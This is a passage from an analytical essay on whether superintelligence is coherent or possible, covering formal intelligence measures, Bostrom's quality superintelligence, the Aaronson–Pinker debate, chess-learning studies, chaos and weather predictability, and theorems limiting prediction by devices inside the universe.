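Some critics think that David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem of 1997 rules out general intelligence altogether. According to the theorem, all methods of searching for good solutions do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

The same thing happens with predictions. If every string of five binary digits is equally likely and the first four digits are 1111, only 11111 and 11110 are still possible, and they are equally likely. The first four digits therefore don't help predict the fifth, and even the cleverest predictor will do no better than a coin flip, which is right half the time.

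Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they do not weight environments equally. That is correct, but it means the measure can't do without unequal weights. Hibbard (2011), in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, adapted their measure to machines with a finite number of internal states and proved a no-free-lunch result for this version. He also showed that the original measure is biased unless the reference machine is constrained. So a measure has to favour some kinds of world to tell agents apart, and the choice of which to favour needs a justification.

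The no free lunch theorem gives no reason to think that superintelligence is impossible. If it did, it would also show that people do no better than chance at anything, because it applies to human brains too. The theorem describes an average that includes vast numbers of problems with no pattern. The real world has plenty of patterns, and people exploit some of them. Another mind could exploit more. The theorem does rule out a mind that is better than others in every conceivable world, but hardly anyone who worries about superintelligence means that.

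### Deciding by vote

Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) compares agents two at a time instead of giving each one a score. Borrowing from the theory of elections, it treats each environment as a vote for the agent that earns more reward there.

Majority voting can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and so can "better in virtually all domains". An ultrafilter avoids such cycles. It is a rule about which sets of environments are large enough to win an election. For every set, either that set or the set of all other environments wins, and the overlap of two winning sets must also win. Suppose A beats B in one winning set, and B beats C in another. In the overlap, A beats both. Since the overlap is also a winning set, A beats C overall.

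An ultrafilter keeps the ranking consistent, but if the list of environments is finite, performance in a single environment settles every comparison. An infinite list makes it possible to avoid this, but then no finite set of environments can settle a comparison. An agent could lose to people at every game, science and trade they have ever practised and still rank above them. It is hard to see how such a ranking could describe what anybody means by "smarter".

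### Does the scale have a top?

Every score on Legg and Hutter's scale lies between 0 and 1. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers whether this upper limit rules out an intelligence explosion. It would in a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, because perfect play is easy to learn. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but that takes far too much computation. A chess program can therefore keep improving without ever reaching perfect play.

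Hutter then imagines a chess program whose intelligence *I* rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. We could just as well measure it by 1/(1 − *I*), which puts programs in the same order. On this scale 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000, so the program's intelligence grows without limit as it approaches perfection, even though its chess is the same on either scale. Hutter prefers the original scale, on which the last thousandth is only a slight improvement. But he also points out that a slight advantage can decide the outcome, as when someone wins a race by a split second.

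We can therefore infer little from the existence of a maximum about how much room there is above us. Hutter thinks people are probably far from the top, but he cannot rule out that we are already "near-optimal goal achievers". Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score either. They point out that much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms in environments made from arbitrary programs.

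Hutter also suggests that we could learn about the most advanced minds by studying how a society of AIXIs would behave. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cautions that an intelligence explosion might stop well below the limits of intelligence, in which case predictions that assume perfect rationality would be wrong about the resulting machines.

### Gaps that no number of steps can close

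When people call a mind better in kind, they seem to mean that no number of ordinary improvements would turn a lesser mind into it. A score between 0 and 1 can't express this. If each improvement adds 0.001, 500 of them will close a gap of 0.5.

The scale also has no clear break near the top. Leike and Hutter show that a computable agent can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's first moves in a table and then doing anything. With ten possible observations at each step, the table would need about 10^100 rows to cover the first hundred steps, and nobody has a general method for filling them in. Legg and Hutter count such a table as intelligent because they define intelligence by what an agent achieves, regardless of how.

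Other orderings do have gaps that cannot be closed in this way. For example, 1,000*n* is larger than *n*² until *n* reaches 1,000, after which *n*² is always larger. Replacing 1,000 with a billion only delays the point at which *n*² overtakes, and no multiplier can prevent it.

Hibbard objected that Legg and Hutter's measure gives easy environments more weight than difficult ones. In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (Hibbard, 2011), he arranges environments in numbered sets of increasing difficulty and defines an agent's intelligence as the number of the hardest set it can pass, so trivial successes no longer add up to a high score.

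Hibbard's test pits a predictor, which tries to guess the next item in a sequence, against an evader, which tries to make the guess wrong. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) argue that it combines two separate ideas. The first is to judge a predictor by how fast the running times of the evaders it learns to predict can grow. The second is a particular way of measuring that growth, which they show how to replace with others.

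Suppose that one predictor can handle every evader whose running time grows in proportion to *n*, and another can also handle those whose running time grows in proportion to *n*². Evaders in the first group would still belong to it if they had a million times as long to compute each move, so the second predictor's advantage is larger than any fixed multiple. Some of Alexander and Hibbard's versions express such advantages in number systems that contain infinitely large numbers.

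*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) uses a different kind of infinite number, the ordinals, which continue counting past the whole numbers. After 1, 2, 3 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω + ω. Programs can encode many of these ordinals, each by describing an ordering of the right shape. Alexander's agents know facts of the form "this program encodes an ordinal", and an agent's level is the smallest ordinal at least as large as every ordinal it can recognise in this way.

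An agent that recognises only the whole numbers is at level ω. One that also recognises ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on is at level ω + ω. If the first agent climbs one level at a time, it will reach ω + 1, then ω + 2, but no finite number of steps will take it to ω + ω. Alexander also proves that an agent that knows certain things about another agent must be at a higher level than that agent. So one mind can, without contradiction, outrank another by more than any finite number of steps.

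But the ranking covers only one skill, recognising very large ordinals, in idealised agents that can know infinitely many facts. Real machines have finite memories and run for a finite time. A machine could cure every cancer without moving up Alexander's scale, and one that did move up might be useless at everything else. Anyone who wants to connect a gap like this with the minds people hope for or fear would have to explain what the better mind can do that the lesser one can't, and why more time or memory wouldn't make up the difference.

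## What would make a mind better in kind and not only faster?

Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing people with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. He has no formula for it.

Bostrom attributes much of our advantage over other animals to particular features of the human brain, not just to speed or numbers. Chimpanzees have no complex language, use only simple tools and plan only a short way ahead. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than we do, and ants live in large, well-organised societies, yet small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many highly developed human abilities. A quality superintelligence would surpass us by at least as much as we surpass elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

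Bostrom's other comparison is with conditions such as congenital amusia, which leaves people unable to recognise or hum a simple tune although their minds work normally in most other ways. He infers that a normal mind needs specialised circuits as well as general processing power, and that there may be useful talents no human has. He thinks we would become superintelligent if we gained one as valuable as language.

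These examples show that a mind can lack something that speed would not supply, but not that human minds do. People with amusia can learn from everyone else that they are missing something, but if all humans lacked an ability, there would be nobody to tell us.

Bostrom's definition also requires the system to be "vastly qualitatively smarter" than a human mind, and Pinker's complaint about circular definitions applies to this phrase. Bostrom admits that the concept is murky. One can explain a word by pointing to examples, as parents do with "red", but only if the examples help people classify new cases. Bostrom's examples of elephants and amusia don't help much in deciding whether an AI that proves a theorem nobody else could prove is better in kind or has only tried more possibilities.

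### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it could eventually do by first building something better. He claims the speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach, because each could in time create the others. By the same reasoning, people have the same indirect reach if they can ever build a superintelligence. Any difference in kind between us and a superintelligence must therefore lie in direct reach.

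The AI researcher Yorick Wilks finds Bostrom's claim about indirect reach odd. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), he asks why a vastly faster mind should make leaps in quality when speed and quality are independent. He argues that the quality of AI improved because of better theories and algorithms and larger capacity, not because of faster processors alone. But Bostrom's claim only requires that the fast mind can do research. If human engineers would build a better kind of mind after a thousand years, engineers who think a thousand times faster might need only about a year, plus time spent waiting for experiments. If human engineers would never succeed, extra speed might not help, and Bostrom's claim would fail.

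The three forms differ more in direct reach. A fast mind is good at long chains of steps that must happen in order, while a large group is good at work that can be divided into parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact online. Someone who thinks and acts ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one.

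Bostrom suspects that a qualitatively better mind could solve the widest range of problems, because some problems may be practically impossible for a mind that is only faster or for many minds working together. He expects these problems to have many interdependent parts and no steps that can be checked separately. Some kinds of art and strategy may be like this. Bostrom doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could have produced a novel equal to Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

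### Can people think anything that can be thought?

Critics can use the mathematics of computation to argue that no problem is beyond us in principle. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other. Turing showed that even a machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time, following a table of rules, can do this. A person can follow the same rules with pencil and paper, so given enough paper and time, a person could carry out every computation inside a superintelligent AI.

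The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, concludes that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that computers can supply any speed or memory we lack. If we lack something no computer could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he regards that claim as an appeal to the supernatural.

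In *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch extends the argument to specialised brain circuits. Suppose someone is born without the part of the brain responsible for mathematical insight. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals could replace it. This is a direct reply to Bostrom's argument from missing abilities. If some possible mind has a talent that humans lack, we could add it to ourselves.

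Deutsch's conclusion still allows enormous differences between minds. In the same interview, he guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If so, the difference between a chimpanzee and Einstein is largely one of programming. A defender of quality superintelligence could say the same about the difference between Einstein and a future machine.

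Being able to compute something is also far from understanding it. One participant in the forum discussion says that with endless paper and time they could probably calculate a value of the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function, but that this has little to do with understanding the result. Another says they could have taught their kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but the child would have had no idea what it was for.

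Deutsch doesn't equate computing with explaining either. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him describing science as seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, and criticising and testing them. If explaining requires guessing, the universality of computation can't by itself show that people can guess every good explanation. Something people can't explain also needn't be inexplicable or supernatural, just as quantum theory is neither, although chimpanzees can't follow it.

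Another argument against a difference in kind is that people who predict superintelligence are describing only better equipment. On this view, faster processors, larger memories and instant sharing between copies add no new way of thinking. In one version, there are exactly eight ways for any mind to cope with missing information, scarce resources and conflicting demands, and a machine could only use the same eight more efficiently.

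Even if that list is complete, it does little to settle whether one mind can be better in kind than another. A terrible chess program and AlphaZero are both built from the same few logical operations, such as AND, OR and NOT, arranged differently. But people who make the equipment argument have a good point that a machine with ordinary faults could do great harm if it ran a power grid at electronic speed, whether or not it thought in a new way.

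### Why speed can't always replace method

Bostrom accepts that an average person with unlimited paper and time could imitate a universal machine. He replies that a system should be judged by what it can achieve with limited memory in a reasonable time. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps problems require, shows how much these limits matter.

Imagine a lock with *n* switches, each of which can be up or down. There are 2^*n* possible settings, and only one opens the lock. This is how long it takes to try them all:

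| Switches | Settings | At a billion a second | A thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | about 10^18 | 37 years | 13 days |
| 70 | about 10^21 | 37,000 years | 37 years |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 40 trillion years | 40 billion years |

Since 2^10 is about a thousand, each thousandfold speed-up lets the machine handle only ten more switches in the same time. But someone who can hear a faint click whenever a switch moves into the right position can open the 100-switch lock in at most 200 moves, since no switch needs more than two.

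Some real problems become far easier with a better method. One is calculating a determinant, a number computed from a square grid of numbers that shows, for example, whether a set of equations has exactly one solution. For a grid of 25 rows and 25 columns, the standard formula adds or subtracts about 1.6 × 10^25 products. A computer that handled a billion products a second would need about 490 million years. Elimination, the method many students learn for solving simultaneous equations, takes roughly 10,000 simple operations. At one operation a minute, a person could finish in about a week of continuous work.

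A slow mind with a good method can beat a vastly faster one without it, even though both could carry out the same computations in principle. Deutsch concedes a similar point when he tells Patel that some cases of the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve.

But a good method doesn't always exist. If the lock doesn't click and a wrong setting gives no other clue to the right one, even a superintelligence that has to open it by its switches can do no better than try the settings one by one. On average, it would have to try about half of them.

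Results in complexity theory also tend to concern exact answers to the hardest cases. A delivery company can accept a route that is 2% too long, and the best route through its particular cities may be easy to find. Complexity theory therefore shows that more speed sometimes can't make up for a worse method, but it doesn't show how often that is true in science, business or war.

### Einstein, a thousand times faster

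In their 2022 debate, Aaronson and Pinker argued about whether speed would be enough in physics. Aaronson had no general definition of superintelligence, so he offered the example of an AI that says whatever Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. If it knew the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, and thousands of copies of them all.

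Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and Pinker did not think that producing such advice in seconds instead of years would be superintelligent. He also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold speed-up would be a "rounding error" in the search for a correct one. In his view, progress depends on looking in the right places, and therefore on "the quality of the intelligence, not just its raw speed".

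One reader objected that the search would simply run a thousand times faster. Both of them have a point. A thousandfold speed-up cuts the time to open the first lock from 37 years to 13 days, but it only cuts the time for the second from 40 trillion years to 40 billion. Nobody knows whether finding the next great theory is more like opening the first lock or the second.

Aaronson answered that Pinker had changed the example. Aaronson starts with a simulated Einstein, who already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, and then speeds him up. He could have imagined a mind with greater talent, but he wanted to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible.

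To explain why speed isn't enough, Pinker had to say that some minds search better than others, and defenders of quality superintelligence need the same distinction. He can still deny that this quality is general, since Einstein searched well in physics and, in Pinker's view, badly in politics. But if some minds search better than others within physics, a machine could search better there than Einstein did.

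In a comment on the debate, the computer scientist Ernest Davis illustrated the case for quality by imagining a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. At a thousand times the speed, this man would probably write thousands of mediocre papers. Davis also doubted that anyone could be confident about how much more a faster Einstein would have discovered after general relativity.

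History offers a little evidence on this. In the 4 gravitons post *Einstein-Years*, a theoretical physicist notes that Einstein lived for 76 years and spent the last few decades on a unified theory, without any useful progress that the physicist knows of. The post attributes this more to a poor match between Einstein's interests and the remaining problems than to his age. Any single genius might stop making progress in the same way. A simulated community that kept producing new geniuses would avoid this problem, since a century of work by many physicists produced the Standard Model, the current theory of fundamental particles.

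Adding more people may help less than expected, however. Bostrom imagines a planet with a million times Earth's population and 700,000 scientists of Newton's or Einstein's calibre living at once. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose about as much. Others reply that the easy discoveries come first. A graphene researcher recalls that the material's discoverers needed a fairly simple experiment, but a few years later a publishable result required a delicate stack of several flawless layers. The estimate is rough and depends on what counts as significant, but it gives reason to doubt that a million times as many people would make science a million times as fast.

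### A test for differences in kind

These arguments suggest a way to define quality without the word "smarter". One mind is better in kind than another at a task if it can do the task and the other could not do it with any feasible amount of extra time or number of extra people. The weaker mind may use paper and ordinary tools, but it cannot count building a better mind to do the task for it. Otherwise, a mind that can do the task would count as no better than one that can only build a mind that can.

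A computer can multiply two 100-digit numbers almost instantly. A person could do it too, with about 10,000 small multiplications and perhaps a few days, so the computer is only faster. The difference between humans and chimpanzees seems to be one of kind, because a million chimpanzees would not discover quantum theory in a million years without first evolving into something else.

The definition classifies some differences wrongly, though. Suppose a supercomputer performs 10^18 operations a second. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation a second nonstop, they would need about four years to match one second of its work and more than 300,000 years to match a day. No feasible effort could make up for that, so the definition would count it as a difference in kind, even though the supercomputer might only be doing simple arithmetic very fast.

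We can fix this by requiring the better mind to succeed with no more computation than the other mind has available. This rules out the supercomputer. A person who uses elimination qualifies as better in kind than a machine that knows only the standard formula for the determinant, because elimination takes 10,000 steps and the formula takes about 10^25.

The amended definition isn't circular, and under it quality could be a better method or a better ability to find one. It applies to one task at a time, so two minds can each be better in kind than the other at different tasks. "Feasible" is vague, but the gap is often so large that the exact boundary doesn't matter.

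The definition is much harder to apply to minds above our own. Nobody knows exactly how to compare the work done by a brain and by an AI. We can also rarely prove that more human effort would have failed. If an AI solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for forty years, they might still have solved it with another forty.

A difference in kind may also be easy to remove, because learning a method from someone else can be far easier than finding it. If someone added elimination to the machine that knows only the formula, its disadvantage would disappear.

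### Does better thinking have to be beyond explanation?

A chess program that beats every grandmaster plays better chess, whether or not anyone can explain its moves. This suggests that whether people can follow a mind's thoughts doesn't settle whether it is better than ours. People often imagine a mind better in kind as one whose thoughts we could never follow, while some critics argue that a result nobody could explain to a person with enough time and background would be noise, not intelligence.

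*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested how much people can learn from the chess program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers, and the researchers searched these numbers for patterns that accompany a purposeful series of moves. They kept the patterns that they could teach to another AI and that contained information missing from human games.

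They then gave puzzles based on these patterns to four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. All four players improved:

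| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the fourth player's improvement was a single extra puzzle. Together, the four players' correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. The new puzzles may have been easier, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines.

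The players' comments make the results more convincing. In one position, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn that sheltered its own king, which opened the board at a bad moment for the opponent. A grandmaster who had missed the idea called it "not natural" but could explain why it worked. That player solved none of the four puzzles based on this pattern before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two afterwards.

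Teaching didn't always succeed. Another pattern involved gaining space while behind in material, and one grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this type before the lesson but missed it in a new one afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people prioritize other things, such as bringing the king to safety. They had also chosen patterns that another AI could learn, so the study shows only that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. They didn't test whether the lessons made anyone a stronger player overall.

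Even when people can't learn a better mind's methods, they can sometimes check its results. In mathematics, a program called Lean can confirm that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones, whoever found it. But people can check a proof without understanding it. Lean could verify a million-page proof that no person could take in, and somebody can follow every line of a short one without seeing why anyone would have thought of it. Still, a mind can outdo the best people and produce some results that they can check. Some defenders of superintelligence expect strategies that we wouldn't recognise as solutions even if we saw them, which is a much stronger claim.

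Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however, because a proof consists entirely of steps that anyone can check separately. Bostrom expected quality to matter most for problems without such steps. A plan to win an election or rescue a failing company can't be fully checked this way. People might be able to judge it only by its outcome, and they would still have to work out whether it succeeded through insight or luck.

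## Could any mind predict everything?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of every object at one moment, and could do any calculation with this information. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for such a mind, which would see the future as clearly as the past. *superintelligence is not omniscience* quotes the passage, including Laplace's remark that human minds will always remain infinitely far from this intelligence.

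A mind that could predict everything is the clearest version of the omniscient machine that Pinker mocks. It is fairly easy to show that no such machine can exist, but harder to say what that implies about a machine that only has to outperform people.

On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing about a radioactive atom today determines when it will decay, so the present doesn't fix the future in the way Laplace assumed. Even the best possible forecaster could give only the odds that the atom will decay within the hour. The part of a forecaster's error that no available information or reasoning could remove is called irreducible error. Some physicists prefer a deterministic reading in which the universe branches and the atom decays at different times in different branches, but observers still can't tell in advance which decay time they will see.

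*Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* (Vastola, 2020) lists chaos, logical incompleteness and physical limits on computation as further obstacles for a Laplacean intelligence that is itself a physical object. A computer inside the universe also has fewer possible states than the whole universe, so it cannot hold a complete description of it.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about it grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, analyses a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. Each collision follows simple geometry, so a student with a ruler and compass could trace the ball's path if they knew exactly where it started.

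Suppose they have its starting line wrong by a tiny distance *d*. The ball then hits the first disk at a slightly different point, where the angle of the surface differs by at least *d*/*R* for a disk of radius *R*. The ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, so the error in its direction is double that, at least 2*d*/*R*. After crossing a gap of length *L*, its position is wrong by at least 2*L*/*R* times *d*. Here 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

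The table compares two starting errors, a tenth of a millimetre and the width of an atom:

| Bounces | Error if it starts at 0.1 mm | Error if it starts at an atom's width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 mm | 0.0000001 mm |
| 3 | 1.25 cm | 0.00001 mm |
| 4 | 6.25 cm | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 39 m | 0.04 mm |
| 12 | useless | 2.4 cm |

Once the error exceeds the radius of a disk, a ball that should hit the centre might miss the disk. The larger starting error grows past the radius on the fourth bounce, and the smaller one on the twelfth. A million times the precision therefore extends the prediction by eight bounces, and each further bounce requires another fivefold improvement.

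Heninger treats an atom's width as the best precision any intelligence could achieve, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how exactly an object can have both a position and a velocity. This limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle would allow an error of about 10^−17 metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. In practice, the jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably make such precision pointless. Even if it didn't, the extra precision would allow the intelligence to predict only about ten more bounces, so the limit on prediction would still be low.

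A mind that can't predict far ahead may still perform very well. Heninger points out that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that score points and send it back. A machine that could watch the ball and nudge it after every bounce would find this even easier, because it would only need to predict one bounce at a time.

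The long-run statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* cautions that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably. A superintelligence might find patterns in these systems that people have missed, but it could not recover most of the information that chaos destroys.

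### How far ahead can anyone see the weather?

In 2023, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* put the useful range of detailed weather simulations at about ten days. Beyond that, the simulations were less accurate than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season.

Better measurements extend the range of a forecast slowly. If the error doubles every two days, halving the initial error adds two days, and making it a thousand times smaller adds about twenty. The gains may be smaller in the real atmosphere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual gusts, grow much faster than errors in large storms. In that case, each improvement in precision adds less time than the last, and even nearly perfect measurements would not extend forecasts beyond a few weeks.

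AI has made forecasts faster and often more accurate, but it has not removed this horizon. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and Google released WeatherNext 2 that November. Both AI models forecast up to 15 days ahead.

In 2025, the atmospheric scientists Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim got a more surprising result with GraphCast, an earlier Google model. They repeatedly adjusted the initial weather conditions they gave it until its forecasts fitted what had happened afterwards. The forecasts then remained better than the historical average for more than 30 days. If the adjustments only corrected errors in the original measurements, this would suggest that the limit on weather forecasting is well beyond two weeks.

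Some of the adjustments probably did, but others compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted data to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21%, compared with 86% for GraphCast's ten-day forecasts. AI models may also be unreliable for estimating the limit of predictability. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, which makes the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Nobody could have made Vonich and Hakim's forecasts at the time, since the adjustments depended on knowing the later weather. Weather forecasts may still have considerable room to improve, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

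### The forecast that proves itself wrong

Some predictions fail because something reacts to them. Suppose a computer must print 0 or 1 at noon to predict which of two lamps, numbered 0 and 1, will light up at one o'clock. A sensor reads the printout and switches on the other lamp. If *P* is the prediction and *A* is the lamp that lights up, the prediction is correct only if *A* = *P*, but the sensor ensures that *A* = 1 − *P*. Both equations hold only if *P* is one half, which the computer isn't allowed to print.

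Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* calls a machine like this counterpredictive and notes that it is easy to show one could exist. It requires only some cheap electronics, not free will or randomness. More computing power wouldn't help the predictor. It could know exactly how the sensor works, and even which lamp will light up, but it still couldn't print the right number.

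From outside the universe, Laplace's intelligence could predict the whole episode, including what the computer will print, because nothing inside would react to its prediction. The paradox therefore concerns predictors that are part of the world they predict, as any machine that people could build would be.

Many public forecasts can be correct even though people react to them. Suppose a town is voting on a new swimming pool. The pool would get 60% of the vote if the forecast were 50%, but each extra point in the forecast lowers its support by half a point because some supporters don't bother to vote. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because support would drop to 55%, but a forecast of about 56.7% would come true. The forecaster can find this number because support changes gradually with the forecast, whereas the lamps switch abruptly from one answer to the other.

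Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a deterministic world, no machine could predict all of its own future. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, went further and tried to show that some human choices are unpredictable even if the predictor keeps its forecast secret. He imagines a person who mainly wants to prove the predictor wrong, as can happen in cards, business, love and war. This person knows everything the predictor knows about them and has time to work out what follows.

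Suppose the predictor's information implies that the person will choose tea. The person can work this out too, and will choose coffee. The prediction is then false, so Scriven concludes that the information must either contain an error or imply nothing about the choice. The predictor can't solve this by anticipating the trick and switching its prediction to coffee, because the person can work out the final prediction however many times it changes.

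In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson pointed out that this argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the person both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. But each has to work out what the other's calculation will lead to, so the more one of them calculates, the more the other may have to.

Suppose, for example, that the predictor and the person can each finish only by doing more steps than the other. If the predictor can do a million steps and the person a thousand, the predictor finishes and the person doesn't, so the secret prediction comes true. If the numbers are reversed, the predictor runs out of time and has to guess. Scriven's argument requires both to finish, which is impossible here.

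Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be some person it can't predict, but they deny that Scriven has shown there could be one person whom no predictor could predict. So Scriven's argument doesn't show that a contrary person could avoid being predicted by a machine that can calculate far more than they can and keeps its predictions secret. This reply doesn't apply to the lamps, because the sensor reads the prediction and doesn't need to calculate anything.

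Scriven also mentions a more practical defence, leaving the decision to chance. If a person picks one of *n* options with a quantum randomiser, no predictor can expect to be right more than one time in *n*. But the person then has to accept whichever option comes up, even a bad one.

### A blind spot for every predictor

David Wolpert, who helped prove the no free lunch theorem, gives a more general version of the paradox in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). In prediction, observation and memory alike, he says, somebody sets up a device to answer a yes-or-no question about the universe, and it eventually gives an answer. In his terms, a device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, there is a way to set it up that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?"

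Every such device has a question it can't answer correctly. If it is asked, "Will your answer to this question be no?", answering yes is wrong because it didn't answer no, and answering no is wrong because it did. Wolpert shows that this failure doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or a lack of computing power. Even if somebody loaded the correct answer into the device in advance, the device wouldn't be guaranteed to give it.

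Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, there is a possible device that can infer it. A second machine might easily predict that the first will answer no, for instance, though there would be something else it could not infer. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* therefore overstates the theorem when it presents it as proof that some quantities lie beyond every device inside a universe.

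Two devices can't both be infallible about each other if people can set up each one independently of the other. If they were, someone could set up device A to always give the same answer as device B, and B to always give the opposite answer to A. Their answers would then have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

A milder limit applies to machines that are allowed to make mistakes. In one simple case, Wolpert rates each machine's accuracy about the other from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfection, and proves that the product of the two ratings can't exceed 1/4. Both machines could score 1/2, for example, but if one scored 1, the other could score at most 1/4.

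Wolpert counts a device as controlling something only if it can also infer it, so the same limits apply to control. His later *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the result for both inference and control. A universe can contain at most one device that people can set up independently of the rest and that predicts or controls all the others with guaranteed accuracy. Even that device could not infallibly predict itself.

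Aaronson was not very impressed by the theorem. He told Scientific American that it had always seemed "pretty obvious" to him that being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it, and he doubted that Laplace would have disagreed. He did think it could be useful to spell out the assumptions. It is useful here because the proof makes clear that the limit is narrow, since a machine could fail on questions about its own answers and still be right about every earthquake, election and disease.

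Shane Legg, who helped devise the universal measure of intelligence, proved a similar result in his 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* He considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit, with unlimited time, memory and data. He counted a program as successful if it eventually stopped making mistakes. He showed that every such program fails on some sequence that another program can produce.

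The proof builds the sequence one digit at a time by running the predictor on the digits so far, starting with none, and writing down the opposite of its prediction. For example, a predictor might always expect whichever digit has been more common so far, and expect 0 if there is a tie. It first predicts 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then predicts 1, so the next digit is 0. The digits are now tied, so it predicts 0 again and the next digit is 1. The sequence continues as 101010 and so on, and the predictor gets every digit wrong even though the pattern is easy to spot.

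Giving probabilities instead of definite predictions doesn't avoid the problem, because the sequence can always continue with a digit that the predictor considers no more than 50% likely. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal method of learning from experience. Such a method would have to detect every computable pattern and be computable, and no method can do both. AIXI's method of prediction detects every computable pattern but isn't computable.

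For every program that fails to predict a sequence, another can learn that sequence. Legg proves that, for any *n*, some predictors can learn every sequence produced by a program of up to *n* bits. But these predictors must themselves be at least about *n* bits long. So there is always a more powerful predictor, but predictors can't stay simple as they become more powerful.

Legg's examples of these powerful predictors are impractically slow, since they run every program of up to *n* bits at once. For *n* = 100, that is more than 10^30 programs. His theorem therefore doesn't establish how well a machine with realistic computing power could predict. It also matters whether the source of a sequence reacts to the predictor. Rival traders who studied a predictor's every move might produce something like the sequences that defeat it, but planets don't change course in response to astronomers'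 predictions.

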